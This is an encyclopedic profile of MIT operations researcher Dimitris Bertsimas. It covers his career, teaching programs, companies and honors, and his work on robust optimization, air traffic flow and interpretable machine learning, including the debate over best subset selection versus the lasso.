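# Dimitris Bertsimas, MIT operations researcher, and his turn to interpretable machine learning

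## Who is Dimitris Bertsimas, and what has he built at MIT?

Dimitris Bertsimas (born 1962) is a Greek-born applied mathematician and operations researcher who has taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology since 1988. He is the Boeing Professor of Operations Research at the MIT Sloan School of Management. Since September 2024 he has also run MIT Open Learning, the office responsible for the university's online courses. His research covers transportation, finance, medicine and machine learning. He has also started a master's program, a widely taken online course and, by his own count, ten companies.

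Bertsimas is easy to confuse with Dimitri Bertsekas, another Greek applied mathematician who studied at the same university in Athens, earned a doctorate at MIT and held a chair there. Bertsekas worked in the electrical engineering department and died on June 3, 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Dimitri Bertsekas*. John Tsitsiklis, also of MIT, wrote textbooks with both men, which adds to the confusion.

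Operations research uses mathematics to help organizations make better decisions, such as which truck takes which deliveries, how many nurses work the night shift, or how to divide a fund among shares. Its main tool is optimization, finding the choice that makes a stated quantity as large or as small as possible within given limits. In integer optimization, some of the choices must be whole numbers, often 1 for yes and 0 for no. If other choices may be fractions, the problem is called mixed-integer.

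The whole-number rule causes most of the difficulty. Suppose a workshop earns $500 on a cabinet, which takes 6 days of labor and 1 load of timber, and $400 on a bench, which takes 4 days and 2 loads. It has 24 days and 6 loads. With x cabinets and y benches, the problem is to maximize 500x + 400y while keeping 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6. If fractions were allowed, the best plan would be 3 cabinets and 1.5 benches, for $2,100, but the workshop can't sell half a bench. Rounding up to 2 benches takes 26 days of labor, 2 more than the workshop has, and rounding down to 1 earns only $1,900. The best whole-number plan is 4 cabinets and no benches, for $2,000, which can't be found by rounding the fractional answer. A problem with two products can be solved by hand, but fifty yes-or-no choices allow about a quadrillion combinations, so a computer needs a way to rule out most of them without checking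 each one. Bertsimas has worked on problems of this kind since his doctoral thesis.

### From Athens to the Sloan School

Bertsimas grew up in Athens, the only child of an engineer and an elementary school teacher. In a graduation speech on his website, *Dimitris Bertsimas*, he recalls deciding to finish the five-year, 60-class electrical engineering course at the National Technical University of Athens (NTUA) in four years, to find out where his limits were. His father advised against it because weaker grades might keep him out of a top doctoral program. He finished in four years anyway and entered MIT's applied mathematics department in 1985.

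At MIT he came across the Operations Research Center and set himself a similar target of completing the doctoral requirements of both programs in three years. He earned a master's in operations research in 1987 and his doctorate in 1988. His advisors were the mathematician Daniel Kleitman and Amedeo Odoni, a specialist in air transportation.

The Sloan School hired him as an assistant professor the same year. He became an associate professor in 1992, took up his first named chair in 1994 and has held the Boeing chair since 1997. According to NTUA's (2025) account of a lecture he gave there, he was 26 when he joined the MIT faculty and 32 or younger when he became a full professor. He co-directed the Operations Research Center from 2006 to 2019, then served as associate dean of business analytics until 2025, when he became associate dean for online education and artificial intelligence.

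In the speech, Bertsimas also recalls a failed attempt in the summer of 1989 to prove that a central algorithm in optimization was faster than anyone had thought possible. He and his wife were moving house at the time, and she still complains that he did not help because he expected the proof any minute. He credits the attempt with deepening his understanding of the subject.

A more lasting change of direction followed in 2009. Bertsimas's father died of gastric cancer in March, an aunt died in April, and his mother died of complications of diabetes in August. Bertsimas says these deaths led him to begin a research program in personalized medicine, which tailors treatment to each patient. He gave the same account in a March 2026 lecture, which MIT News reported in *On algorithms, life, and learning*. Two of the program's early papers, written with students, dealt with gastric cancer and with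 diabetes.

Bertsimas writes that researchers should choose a project by assuming it succeeds completely and then asking whether people would live better, later students would learn something different, or anyone would understand the world better. If the answer is no, he thinks nobody should do the work, and in his experience it often is. He says it took him more than a decade to arrive at this view, and he includes his younger self among the researchers "who aim to impress rather than change the world".

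The test has to be answered before the work begins, which is awkward for theory because a theorem's uses may turn up decades later. Much theory still meets his third criterion, understanding. Less theory would meet the version he gave MIT (2025), in which solving an important problem should change teaching or industry "Not in 50 years, but in two years."

What he is proudest of, on his own account, is his doctoral students. The published totals disagree because they come from different years:

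- In August 2024, MIT's provost at the time, Cynthia Barnhart, gave 97 completed theses (Barnhart (2024), in *Dimitris Bertsimas Appointed Vice Provost for Open Learning*).
- MIT gave 103 in the spring of 2025 and put his recent pace at about five students a year.
- MIT News gave 106 in March 2026, the same number that Bertsimas gives for 2025, with another 19 students then at work.

On his site, he also claims more than 350 papers and eight books. His MIT Sloan faculty page, *Dimitris Bertsimas*, still gives totals of 59 doctoral students and 200 papers, which are plainly years out of date.

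### The analytics degree

The largest thing Bertsimas has built inside the business school is the Master of Business Analytics, a twelve-month degree in using data to make decisions. Bertsimas and his official MIT biography, *Vice Provost for Open Learning*, both date its launch to 2013, but the first students didn't arrive until 2016. According to the school's launch announcement, the first class would enter that fall, and MIT Sloan (2017) also described the degree as "launched in 2016". Bertsimas probably began developing it in 2013.

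MIT Sloan and the Operations Research Center designed the program for recent graduates with a strong background in mathematics, computing and statistics. Students take courses in the fall and spring. In the summer, small teams spend ten weeks at a company working on a real data problem, then write a report and present it to the company and the faculty. Tuition was $75,000 when the program began.

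The first class had 16 students, according to Poets&Quants' *MIT's Sloan School of Management*. The school planned to reach a steady 60 by 2020, and MIT Sloan's *Class of 2027 Profile* shows 82 enrolled. Barnhart wrote in 2024 that more than 1,000 people apply each year for 80 places.

MIT also says that the degree has ranked first in the world since its inception, which is nearly true. The ranking comes from QS, a British company that rates universities. GMAC's *10 best master's in business analytics for 2027 (QS)* (2026), from the council that runs the GMAT admissions test, reports that MIT has led the QS table every year since 2019 except 2024. In that edition, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) scored 100 points and MIT 99.9. The two schools tied for first in the 2026 edition, and MIT held first place alone in the 2027 edition.

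A tenth of a point is weak evidence of which degree is better, and QS gives no direct credit for teaching. It surveys academics, employers and business school staff, and gives employability the most weight, at 30%. The program, which now costs $96,884, still has a strong record.

### The Analytics Edge

His best-known course is older than the degree. In 2011 Bertsimas approached Allison O'Hair, then a graduate student, about rebuilding an analytics elective for MBA students around applications instead of methods. They began teaching it in spring 2012. An online version opened on March 4, 2014, on edX, a platform for free university courses. Later MIT announcements give the year as 2013, but the 2014 date comes from MIT News' *New MITx course shares how data has changed healthcare, dating, and baseball*, which was written for the opening.

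Each part of the course starts with a case, such as the baseball statistics of Moneyball, eHarmony's matchmaking or the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of heart disease. Students then work through the data themselves in R, a free programming language for statistics. The course requires only high-school mathematics. O'Hair insisted that the online problems were the same as those on campus. Instead of doing group projects, as students did on campus, the first online class entered a contest to predict how happy people were from their answers to 100 polling questions.

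By August 2024 the course had drawn hundreds of thousands of learners, according to Feijo's *Dimitris Bertsimas named vice provost for open learning*. MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) also offers the lectures, recitations and homework for free. Bertsimas, O'Hair and William Pulleyblank of West Point turned the material into a textbook of the same name.

### Open Learning

The online course made Bertsimas a plausible choice to run all of MIT's online teaching. The university began an internal search in January 2024, and he sat on the search advisory group until the other members identified him as a candidate. He took office on September 1. The post covers OpenCourseWare, which publishes MIT's teaching materials for free. It also covers the MITx online courses, professional programs and school-level education, and the budget and technology for all of these. He told Feijo that he wanted Open Learning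 to equal, and possibly surpass, the impact of OpenCourseWare.

His main project so far is Universal AI, an online program that teaches artificial intelligence to people without a technical background. Universities, hospitals, companies and a group of refugee and displaced learners began trying it in the summer of 2025, and MIT opened it to the public on May 12, 2026. According to MIT News' *Universal AI is "a pathway to AI fluency"*, five core courses cover topics from programming and machine learning through language models to decision-making, explainability and ethics. Six more apply the material to fields including medicine, entrepreneurship and energy. The first core course is free. Students use a new platform, MIT Learn, where an AI assistant called AskTIM answers questions about the lectures and tutors them through assignments.

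Universal AI is the first part of a wider plan called Universal Learning. Bertsimas promised in *Perspective* that courses on climate, energy and biology would come later in 2026, followed by courses on manufacturing and health care.

His old university in Athens, NTUA, was an early partner. In early 2026 its newsletter *Σημαντικά Νέα* (2026) announced that the whole university community would get access to Universal AI and that NTUA faculty would help produce material. The cement group TITAN, the consulting firm Accenture and two Greek foundations are paying for it. The newsletter calls the arrangement the first of its kind for a Greek university.

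In his March 2026 lecture, Bertsimas said he wants MIT's online courses to reach a billion learners. The Analytics Edge, a great success for an online course, reached hundreds of thousands in about a decade. A billion would be more than a thousand times as many. MIT's launch announcement for Universal AI included no enrollment figures, and the program has been public for only a few months, which is too short a time to judge its reach.

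### The companies

Bertsimas founded his first company on record, Dynamic Ideas, in 1999. It built mathematical models for managing investment portfolios, including how to trade and allow for taxes. In August 2002, the financial arm of American Express bought its assets for an undisclosed price, ThinkAdvisor reported in *American Express Acquires Analytical Firm* (2002).

The firm's four employees moved to American Express, where they took charge of the US shares in one of the company's mutual funds and built the models into other products, according to Financial Planning's *American Express Acquires Dynamic Ideas to Expand Quantitative Capabilities*. Bertsimas became a consultant to American Express and continued teaching at MIT.

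The name survives in Dynamic Ideas Press, which publishes scientific books, including most of his own, and in Dynamic Ideas Financial, which gives financial advice. MIT Sloan lists several other ventures, including the asset manager Alpha Dynamics, the consulting company P2 Analytics, and MyA Health, which gives personalized advice about health care.

Benefits Science, which began in 2012, sells software to employers who pay their workers' medical costs themselves instead of buying insurance. The software predicts those costs, then uses optimization to find the health plan design that best meets the employer's limits on premiums and other terms. In 2019 Bertsimas was the firm's chief scientist, and Benefits Science Technologies (2019) described a team with seven PhDs.

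Two more companies, Interpretable AI and AlphaRoute, bring the number of named analytics firms to eight of the ten he counts. *Develop More Accurate Machine Learning Models with MIP*, from the optimization software maker Gurobi, introduces him as a co-founding partner of Interpretable AI, which sells software for building interpretable models, meaning prediction models simple enough for a person to follow how they reach each answer. AlphaRoute, a transportation company, named him as a co-founder in a 2025 press release carried by Automotive World, *Co-founder of AlphaRoute honored by MIT for advancing operational efficiency*. In his biography, he mentions the sale of only one of these businesses, Dynamic Ideas.

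Bertsimas says he loves his job as a professor but keeps starting companies because research and teaching touch a limited number of lives. Other people could in principle spread a scientist's ideas, but he observes that the few scientists whose research affected millions "created the companies themselves". He calls money an enabler and says it is not his main motive.

This is doubtful as a general rule, even in his own field. George Dantzig devised the simplex method, still a standard procedure for solving optimization problems, while working as a mathematician for the US Air Force, and it spread mostly through other people's software. The two Bertsimas companies with available staff figures also don't look like the vehicles for mass impact he has in mind. One had four employees when it was sold, and the other had seven PhDs. Their methods may have reached many more people through American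 Express's funds and employers' health plans, but nobody seems to have published a count.

### Honors

The National Academy of Engineering elected Bertsimas in 2005 for his contributions to optimization theory and stochastic systems (systems that change partly at random) and for applications in finance and transportation.

His most important prizes come from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. In 2019 he shared its John von Neumann Theory Prize, which rewards fundamental and sustained contributions to the theory of the field, with Jong-Shi Pang of the University of Southern California. INFORMS's *John von Neumann Theory Prize* lists Tsitsiklis and Bertsekas, whose name is easily confused with Bertsimas's, as the 2018 winners. Also in 2019, he received the INFORMS President's Award for contributions to the welfare of society.

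Benefits Science Technologies told the press that both awards were for his work on decision trees, models that predict through a short series of questions about a case. The company was selling products based on those trees. The von Neumann prize goes to a body of work, typically one that has proved its value over time. By 2019 Bertsimas had worked on optimization theory for three decades, so the trees were at most a small part of the reason he won.

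INFORMS's *Dimitris J. Bertsimas* lists his awards since 1988, when he won a dissertation prize. They include the Erlang Prize in 1996, the Farkas Prize of the society's optimization section in 2008, and the Lanchester Prize in 2021 for a book on machine learning. He and Alexandre Jacquillat, a colleague at Sloan, won the Harold W. Kuhn Award in 2024, and in 2025 he received an award for responsible research in operations management.

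In May 2025 MIT gave him its Killian Award for 2025–26, the highest honor the faculty gives one of its members. The citation praised his "contributions to theory and practice" and his leadership in education. The winner must give a public lecture, and he gave his to more than 300 people on March 19, 2026. In January 2026 Sloan had announced an honorary doctorate from his old university in Greece.

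## What did he contribute to operations research, and which books carry it?

Much of Bertsimas's work in operations research concerns decisions people must make before they know all the facts. A courier sets a route without knowing which customers will have parcels, and a factory orders materials without knowing exactly how much each product will use. His doctoral thesis was about problems like the courier's. The method he is best known for came about fifteen years later and handles uncertain numbers in almost any optimization problem.

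### One route for every day

The simplest problem in his thesis, *Probabilistic Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (1988), is a variant of the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places. In real deliveries the set changes from day to day, and a company may lack the time or the computers to work out a new shortest route every morning. Bertsimas studied an alternative called a priori optimization, in which the company plans one route through every possible customer. Each day the driver follows it in order, skipping the stops that don't need a visit.

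Suppose a depot is at the southwest corner of a grid of streets. Customer A is 5 blocks north of it, B is 4 north and 4 east, C is 5 north and 5 east, and D is 5 east. The shortest route through all four, in the order A, B, C, D, is 22 blocks. If only B has no parcel, the driver goes straight from A to C and covers 20 blocks, the shortest possible distance for the remaining customers. The same is true if only A or only C has no parcel. If only D has no parcel, the driver returns to the depot from C and still covers 22 blocks, while a new route (A, C, B) would take 20.

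The best fixed route is the one with the lowest average length over all possible days. Twenty customers make about a million possible days, but the average can be computed without listing them. The driver goes directly from customer i to a later customer j only when both need a visit and nobody between them does. If customers need visits independently, each customer i with probability pᵢ, the chance of that trip is pᵢ × pⱼ, multiplied by (1 − pₖ) for each customer k in between. The average length is the sum of each trip's distance multiplied by its chance.

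Bertsimas, Jaillet and Odoni (1989) showed in *A Priori Optimization* that keeping a fixed route and skipping customers who don't need a visit adds surprisingly little distance compared with replanning each day. When many customers lie at random across an area, the average lengths of the best fixed route and the replanned routes both grow with the square root of the number of customers. They conjectured that the two averages become practically equal. They also found that if each customer rarely needs a visit, the shortest route through all of them can be an arbitrarily bad choice for the fixed route.

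Finding the best fixed route is as hard as the traveling salesman problem, for which no known method is fast in every case. One shortcut is to draw a space-filling curve, a line that winds through the whole area, and visit customers in the order the curve reaches them. Removing a customer doesn't change the order of the others, so planning once and skipping absent customers gives the same route as replanning every morning. In tests on 100-stop problems, Bertsimas and colleagues got good results by starting from this route and moving one stop at a time.

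Odoni, one of his advisors, first posed the routing problem with mail carriers in mind, and Patrick Jaillet analyzed it in an earlier thesis. Bertsimas turned their work into a general approach and applied it to other networks. One unusual example in the 1989 paper is a spy ring in a foreign country. Each agent may know only the agents directly above and below, and the planner wants the structure with the lowest average risk of exposure over future missions.

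### The price of robustness

A priori optimization requires the probability that each customer will need a visit. Planners often know less than that, perhaps only that an item should weigh about 10 kilograms and won't weigh more than 12. If they optimize as if their best estimate were exact, a small error can make the plan impossible, because the best plan tends to use up its limits completely. In the workshop example, making 4 cabinets takes all 24 days of labor, so if a cabinet takes 6.1 days instead of 6, the workshop can't finish.

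Robust optimization looks for the best plan that stays within its limits for every value of the uncertain data in a chosen range, called the uncertainty set. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed a simple version in which every uncertain number takes its worst value at once. Such a plan is very safe, but it sacrifices performance to guard against a coincidence that may almost never happen. Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski later developed less cautious versions, but these turned linear problems into nonlinear ones, which are harder to solve, especially when some choices must be whole numbers.

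Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim found a way to be less cautious and keep the problem linear. Sim was his doctoral student, and Bertsimas supervised Sim's thesis, *Robust optimization*. They set out the method in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). Take a limit of the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, where the x's are the choices, none of them negative. Each coefficient aⱼ is an estimate that could be wrong by up to dⱼ in either direction. The protected limit is

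a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + (the sum of the Γ largest of d₁x₁, …, dₙxₙ) ≤ b

The budget Γ (gamma) is the number of coefficients that can go wrong at once while the plan still works. Suppose a van carries four items of weight 10, each of which might be up to 2 heavier. With Γ = 0, the van needs a capacity of 40. With Γ = 2, it needs 44, enough for any two items to be at their heaviest. With Γ = 4, it needs 48, which is Soyster's answer.

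Which errors would hurt most depends on the plan, which the solver hasn't found yet. Bertsimas and Sim solved this with duality, a standard technique that can turn a maximum inside a problem into a minimum. They replaced the sum of the Γ largest terms with Γz + p₁ + … + pₙ, where z and the p's are extra variables that can't be negative and must satisfy z + pⱼ ≥ dⱼxⱼ for every j. In the van example with Γ = 2, setting z = 2 and every p to 0 gives 2 × 2 = 4, the same extra capacity as before. The problem is still linear, so ordinary software can solve it.

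If at most Γ coefficients are wrong, the plan always stays within the limit, and it may do so even if more are wrong. Bertsimas and Sim proved that the chance of breaking the limit is at most exp(−Γ²/2n), where n is the number of uncertain coefficients. The proof assumes that the coefficients vary independently, stay within their ranges, and are as likely to be too high by any given amount as too low by that amount. With n = 100 and Γ = 30, the bound is exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%. A van carrying 100 of the items above would then need a capacity of 1,060, compared with 1,200 for full protection.

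The saving comes from errors cancelling out, so it grows with the size of the problem. With 10,000 uncertain coefficients, Γ = 300 gives the same 1.1%, and the planner guards against 3% of them being off by the maximum amount instead of 30%. For small problems the bound is nearly useless. With four items and Γ = 2 it is 61%, although the true chance is about 4% if each weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between 8 and 12. The bound also fails when errors are correlated. If rain soaks the cargo, every item gets heavier, and a capacity of 1,060 may not be enough.

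Bertsimas and Sim tried the method on a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable load that fits a weight limit. They had 200 items with estimated weights between 20 and 29, each uncertain by 10%, and a limit of 4,000. The best unprotected load was worth 5,592. Full protection reduced this by 5.5%, to 5,283. With Γ = 36.8 the load was worth 5,506, a loss of only 1.5%, and a sharper version of their bound showed that the chance of overloading was at most 0.57%. Even the loss from full protection was fairly small because the weights varied so little, and wider ranges would increase it.

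The budget also makes computation easier when costs are uncertain. Suppose a planner wants the route whose worst cost over a list of past days is lowest. A computer can easily find a shortest path when the costs are known, but finding the best route against such a list is hard. With a budget, the problem can be solved as a series of ordinary shortest-path problems, at most roughly one for each uncertain cost. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026), in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, call the introduction of budgeted sets a "seminal breakthrough" for this reason, and list uses from investment portfolios to the wine harvest.

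### Choosing the budget

The user has to choose Γ and the ranges. The guarantee does not hold if the ranges are too narrow, but ranges that are too wide make the plan needlessly expensive. The probability bound helps in choosing Γ only if the ranges are right and the errors are independent.

In *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014) used statistical hypothesis tests to build uncertainty sets from past observations. A test rules out probability distributions that fit the observations badly, and the planner builds a set that protects the plan against those that remain. The planner chooses an acceptable chance of failure, and the set shrinks as data accumulate. In experiments on queues and investment portfolios, the sets chosen by their selection procedure performed as well as or better than other data-driven methods. The guarantee requires observations drawn independently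 from the same distribution that will apply in future, which is a strong assumption for prices or demand.

This is a good answer to the general question of where uncertainty sets should come from, but it mostly replaces the budget with sets of other shapes. Planners who want to keep Γ still have little guidance. In October 2026, more than 20 years after Bertsimas and Sim introduced budgeted sets, Fairbrother and colleagues wrote that how to build them from data in a principled way was "largely unknown".

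Their own method fits a budgeted set to a list of observed costs, then measures how far the observations must be scaled up to cover the set and how far the set must be scaled up to cover the observations. In their illustration, these factors are 1.18 and 1.32. Their product, 1.56, means that the resulting plan's worst cost over the observed cases is at most 56% above the lowest achievable. In their experiments, quick approximate methods found sets with guarantees close to the ideal. The guarantee covers only the observed cases, and future cases may differ.

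A broader criticism applies to any robust method in which the planner fixes the size of the uncertainty set in advance. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, point out that many forecasts now come from machine learning models that are usually accurate but have no useful limit on their error. A set large enough to be certain of containing the truth is then too large to give a useful guarantee. They propose choosing a plan whose worst-case cost stays close to the best possible for every size of error, so that the planner doesn't have to commit to one size. A planner using Γ can take the simpler precaution of solving the problem for several budgets and comparing the costs of the resulting plans.

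### Air traffic

Bertsimas also applied integer optimization to air traffic, at a much larger scale. About 26% of US flights in 2007 arrived more than 15 minutes late. Bad weather reduces the number of planes that airports and sectors of airspace can handle. Traffic managers can hold planes on the ground or in the air, slow them down or reroute them. In *An Integer Optimization Approach to Large-Scale Air Traffic Flow Management* (2011), Bertsimas, Lulli and Odoni presented a model that optimizes all these decisions together for every flight. The paper won an INFORMS best paper award in 2013.

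Each yes-or-no variable in the model records whether flight f has reached sector j by time t. Using "by" instead of "at" keeps the rules short. A flight can reach a sector by a given time only if it entered a neighboring sector on its way early enough to cross that one. Such rules allow rerouting without extra variables. The model assigns a higher cost to delay in the air than to delay on the ground, and the cost rises slightly faster than the length of the delay, which favors spreading delays over many flights.

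Software for such problems usually begins by allowing fractional answers, then splits the problem into cases to eliminate them, which can take a very long time. Bertsimas and colleagues added constraints that rule out fractional answers without excluding any valid schedule. In the national-scale tests, the software never had to split the problem to get within 1% of the best possible answer. In a few trials without the added constraints, it found no acceptable answer within an hour.

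The national tests covered 6,475 flights, 30 airports and 145 sectors, which came to about 305,000 variables and 570,000 constraints. A solution took a little over 12 minutes on average, fast enough for the center that manages traffic flow across the United States. Rerouting lowered the total cost by up to about 25%. In one case, with the affected sectors at 40% of normal capacity, it reduced total delay from 831 time units to 714, or 14%. Few flights had to take a longer route. In the most congested case, 399 flights were rerouted, only 58 of them onto longer routes.

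The researchers generated all of these flights at random over a grid of equal sectors and moved a simulated weather front across it. They planned to test the model next on a real day's schedule, and hoped that a version of it would become part of the traffic system that US agencies were developing for 2020–2025. The published results are strong evidence that problems of this size can be solved, but they don't show how much delay the model would prevent on a real day.

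### The books

Bertsimas wrote his main operations research textbooks with colleagues, and they range from introductions for managers to graduate theory.

| Book | Co-authors | First edition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization* | John Tsitsiklis | 1997 | Graduate course on linear problems, including the simplex method, duality and networks |
| *Data, Models, and Decisions* | Robert Freund | 2000 | Probability, statistics and optimization for management students |
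| *Optimization over Integers* | Robert Weismantel | 2005 | Graduate course on the theory and methods of integer optimization |
| *The Analytics Edge* | Allison O'Hair and William Pulleyblank | 2016 | Data analysis taught through real cases |
| *Robust and Adaptive Optimization* | Dick den Hertog | 2022 | Textbook on planning with uncertain data |

On his faculty page, Bertsimas dates the first two to 2008 and 2004, the years of later editions.

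*Robust and Adaptive Optimization* is the book closest to his own research. The robust half covers the approach that he and Sim helped to develop. Adaptive optimization deals with decisions that can wait until more is known. A shop must order January's stock now, but it can set March's order after seeing February's sales. The planner looks for a rule for setting the March order from those sales, which is usually less wasteful than fixing every order in January. *Machine Learning under a Modern Optimization Lens* (2019) belongs to his later work on prediction.

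### The students

Several of his doctoral students became leading researchers, often on questions somewhat removed from his own. Michel Goemans finished his doctorate in 1990 and is now a professor of mathematics at MIT. He and David Williamson won the Fulkerson Prize in 2000 for their work on the maximum cut problem, which is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Their method is fast and always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible result.

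Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis jointly supervised David Gamarnik, whose 1998 thesis was on networks of queues. Gamarnik also became a professor at MIT, where he and Madhu Sudan introduced a way to study why typical cases of some problems are hard for algorithms. In 2022 Gamarnik and Bertsimas published a textbook, *Queueing Theory: Classical and Modern Methods*. Sim became a professor at the National University of Singapore and continued to work on robust optimization.

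## Why did he turn to machine learning, and how well do his interpretable models work?

Bertsimas started his research program in personalized medicine because of his father's cancer, diagnosed in 2007, and three deaths in his family in 2009. When he later told the story to a graduating class, more than half of his research group was working in that field. The work depends on predictions, such as which patients a drug will help, and doctors can check a prediction more easily if the model is simple.

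Bertsimas chose integer optimization because computers had become fast enough to solve problems that statisticians had long treated as hopeless. In *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015), Bertsimas, King and Mazumder estimated that better software alone made solvers about 580,000 times faster between 1991 and 2013. The fastest supercomputers became about 320,000 times faster over a similar period. Multiplying the two gives a speedup of roughly 200 billion times, though that figure is generous for anyone with an ordinary computer.

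Bertsimas made the case in "Statistics and Machine Learning via a Modern Optimization Lens", for which INFORMS gave him its Morse Lectureship in 2013. He and his former doctoral student Jack Dunn developed these ideas in a book, *Machine Learning under a Modern Optimization Lens* (2019), which won the 2021 Lanchester Prize.

### Choosing a few inputs

Suppose a hospital has 30 measurements for each patient and wants to predict the length of stay from only five of them. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and a computer can try them all. With 100 measurements, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10. Standard statistical software could only handle up to around 30 inputs.

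Statisticians call a model sparse if it uses only a few of the available inputs. Best subset selection is the problem of finding the sparse model that fits the data most closely. The model predicts β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ, where the x's are the inputs and the β's are their weights. The goal is to choose the β's that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors, with at most k of them nonzero.

Bertsimas and his co-authors gave each input a yes-or-no variable zⱼ and added two rules:

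−Mzⱼ ≤ βⱼ ≤ Mzⱼ for every j, and z₁ + … + zₚ ≤ k

If zⱼ is 0, the first rule forces βⱼ to 0 and the model doesn't use that input. If zⱼ is 1, the weight can take any value between −M and M. The second rule limits the number of inputs to k. The user must choose M carefully, because too small a value can exclude the best model and too large a value slows the solver.

While it runs, the solver tracks the error of the best model found so far and a lower bound on the error of any allowed model. When the two meet, that model is provably the best. If the user stops early, the gap between them shows how much better another model could be. Quicker approximate methods don't provide this guarantee.

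A quick method still helps as a starting point. Bertsimas and colleagues tested this on records of 350 diabetes patients, looking for the best 20 of 64 inputs. Their quick method took a second and gave an error 15% above the lowest found. The solver alone was still 0.4% above the lowest after 500 seconds. When the solver started from the quick method's answer, it reached the best model in 77 seconds. Proving that a model is the best usually takes far longer than finding it. With 1,000 or more inputs, they found good models in minutes but needed hours for the proof.

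They also compared the method's predictions with those of the lasso, the most popular shortcut. The lasso adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs, instead of limiting the number of inputs. This penalty shrinks all the weights and pushes many to exactly zero. The lasso is extremely fast, but when inputs are closely related it tends to keep several where one would do.

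For most of the tests, the researchers generated artificial data, so they knew which inputs mattered. One set had 50 cases and 1,000 inputs, five of which mattered. In that set, best subset selection gave the most accurate predictions and used the fewest inputs. In others, the lasso predicted about as well as best subset selection but used many more inputs. The researchers conceded that the lasso did slightly better in some examples when the signal was weak.

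### The argument over noise

Three statisticians, including Robert Tibshirani, who introduced the lasso in 1996, repeated and extended the tests. In *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017), Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani called the new method exciting but objected that the original data were unrealistically clean, with a signal at least twice as strong as the noise and often much stronger. When the signal is six times as strong as the noise, a perfect model would explain 86% of the variation in the outcome, which they called "unheard of" in practice. They thought 20% was more typical of noisy real-world data.

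They tested signals from one-twentieth to six times the noise. In a typical set with 500 cases and 100 inputs, the lasso predicted better than best subset selection until a perfect model could explain about 30% of the variation. With 100 cases and 10 inputs, best subset selection predicted better only once that figure reached about 55%. With 1,000 inputs, it often didn't overtake the lasso at any signal level tested.

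Best subset selection gives each chosen input its full weight, so when noise makes it choose the wrong input, the whole weight is wrong. The lasso's shrinkage reduces this error, but with clean data it makes the lasso underestimate real effects.

Two other findings were at least as awkward for Bertsimas. Forward stepwise selection, which adds the most helpful input one at a time, predicted about as well as best subset selection. It had done badly in the original tests because the researchers had chosen its number of inputs by a different rule. The relaxed lasso, which mixes the lasso's weights with unshrunk weights for the same inputs and uses separate data to choose the mix, predicted best overall. For the set with 100 inputs, a full run of lasso models took 0.009 seconds, while best subset selection took about two hours.

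The results with 1,000 inputs are less conclusive. Hastie and colleagues gave the solver three minutes to find the best subset of each size, while the original tests had allowed up to 66 minutes. With 1,000 inputs, the solver proved fewer than two of every 50 models optimal, so, as Hastie and colleagues noted, some of the others may not have been the best subsets. They also measured only prediction, and a doctor may care more about which inputs a model picks.

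Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys replied in *Sparse regression* (2019). They kept the limit on the number of inputs and added a penalty on the squares of the weights to shrink the weights. With this change, they wrote, the objection about noise was "still valid but less obvious". When they let each method choose its own number of inputs, about 80% of those picked by the elastic net, a close relative of the lasso, were irrelevant to the outcome. For best subset selection, the share fell to zero with clean data and was around 30% with noisy data.

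Their main test on real outcomes used the activity of 14,858 genes in 1,145 lung cancer patients to tell two types of tumor apart. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random patient with one tumor type above a random patient with the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every method scored between 0.97 and 0.99, but the exact method and a fast approximation to it used fewer genes, typically about 88 and 65, compared with 114 for the lasso and almost 400 for the elastic net.

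This answers the point about false discoveries well, but Bertsimas and colleagues left out forward stepwise selection and the relaxed lasso, the two fast methods that had matched or beaten best subset selection. The case for best subset selection is therefore strongest when the data are fairly clean and someone will act on the list of inputs it selects. For prediction alone, the relaxed lasso looks like the better first choice.

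Speed is a smaller obstacle now. Once the inputs are chosen, a formula gives the best weights, so the solver only has to search over which inputs to include. Each set it tries also gives a lower bound on the error of other sets, which lets it rule out many of them without trying them. Bertsimas and Van Parys used this approach in *Sparse High-Dimensional Regression* (2017) and reported exact solutions with hundreds of thousands of cases and inputs. The 2019 paper gave a lower figure, tens of thousands within minutes. More data can make the problem easier, because the right inputs stand out more clearly. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Ferry credit the original best subset paper with reviving interest in exact methods and describe a 2026 method that uses graphics chips to handle up to 100,000 inputs.

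### Growing the whole tree at once

Decision trees raise a similar problem. The standard method, CART, dates from 1984 and is greedy. It picks the question that best separates the cases, splits them into two groups, then repeats this within each group. It never changes an earlier question.

Suppose two drugs are safe alone but dangerous together, and a patient who takes neither is also in danger because the illness goes untreated. If a quarter of the patients fall into each of the four groups, asking about just one of the drugs is useless, since half the patients are in danger whatever the answer. A greedy method may therefore start with an irrelevant question that happens to look slightly better. Yet a tree that checks for both drugs classifies every patient correctly.

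Bertsimas and Dunn (2017), in *Optimal classification trees*, used integer optimization to choose all the questions in a tree together. The variables record the question at each branch, where each case ends up and what the tree predicts there. The solver minimizes the number of mistakes plus a penalty for each extra branch, so it adds a branch only when the reduction in mistakes outweighs the penalty.

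On 53 public datasets, their trees were on average 1–2 percentage points more accurate than CART's on new cases. A second version was 3–5 points more accurate than CART. Its questions can combine several inputs, such as whether twice a patient's age plus their weight exceeds 200. These questions are harder to follow, so the second version loses some of the readability that made trees attractive. Bertsimas has a commercial interest in these results through Interpretable AI, the software company he co-founded.

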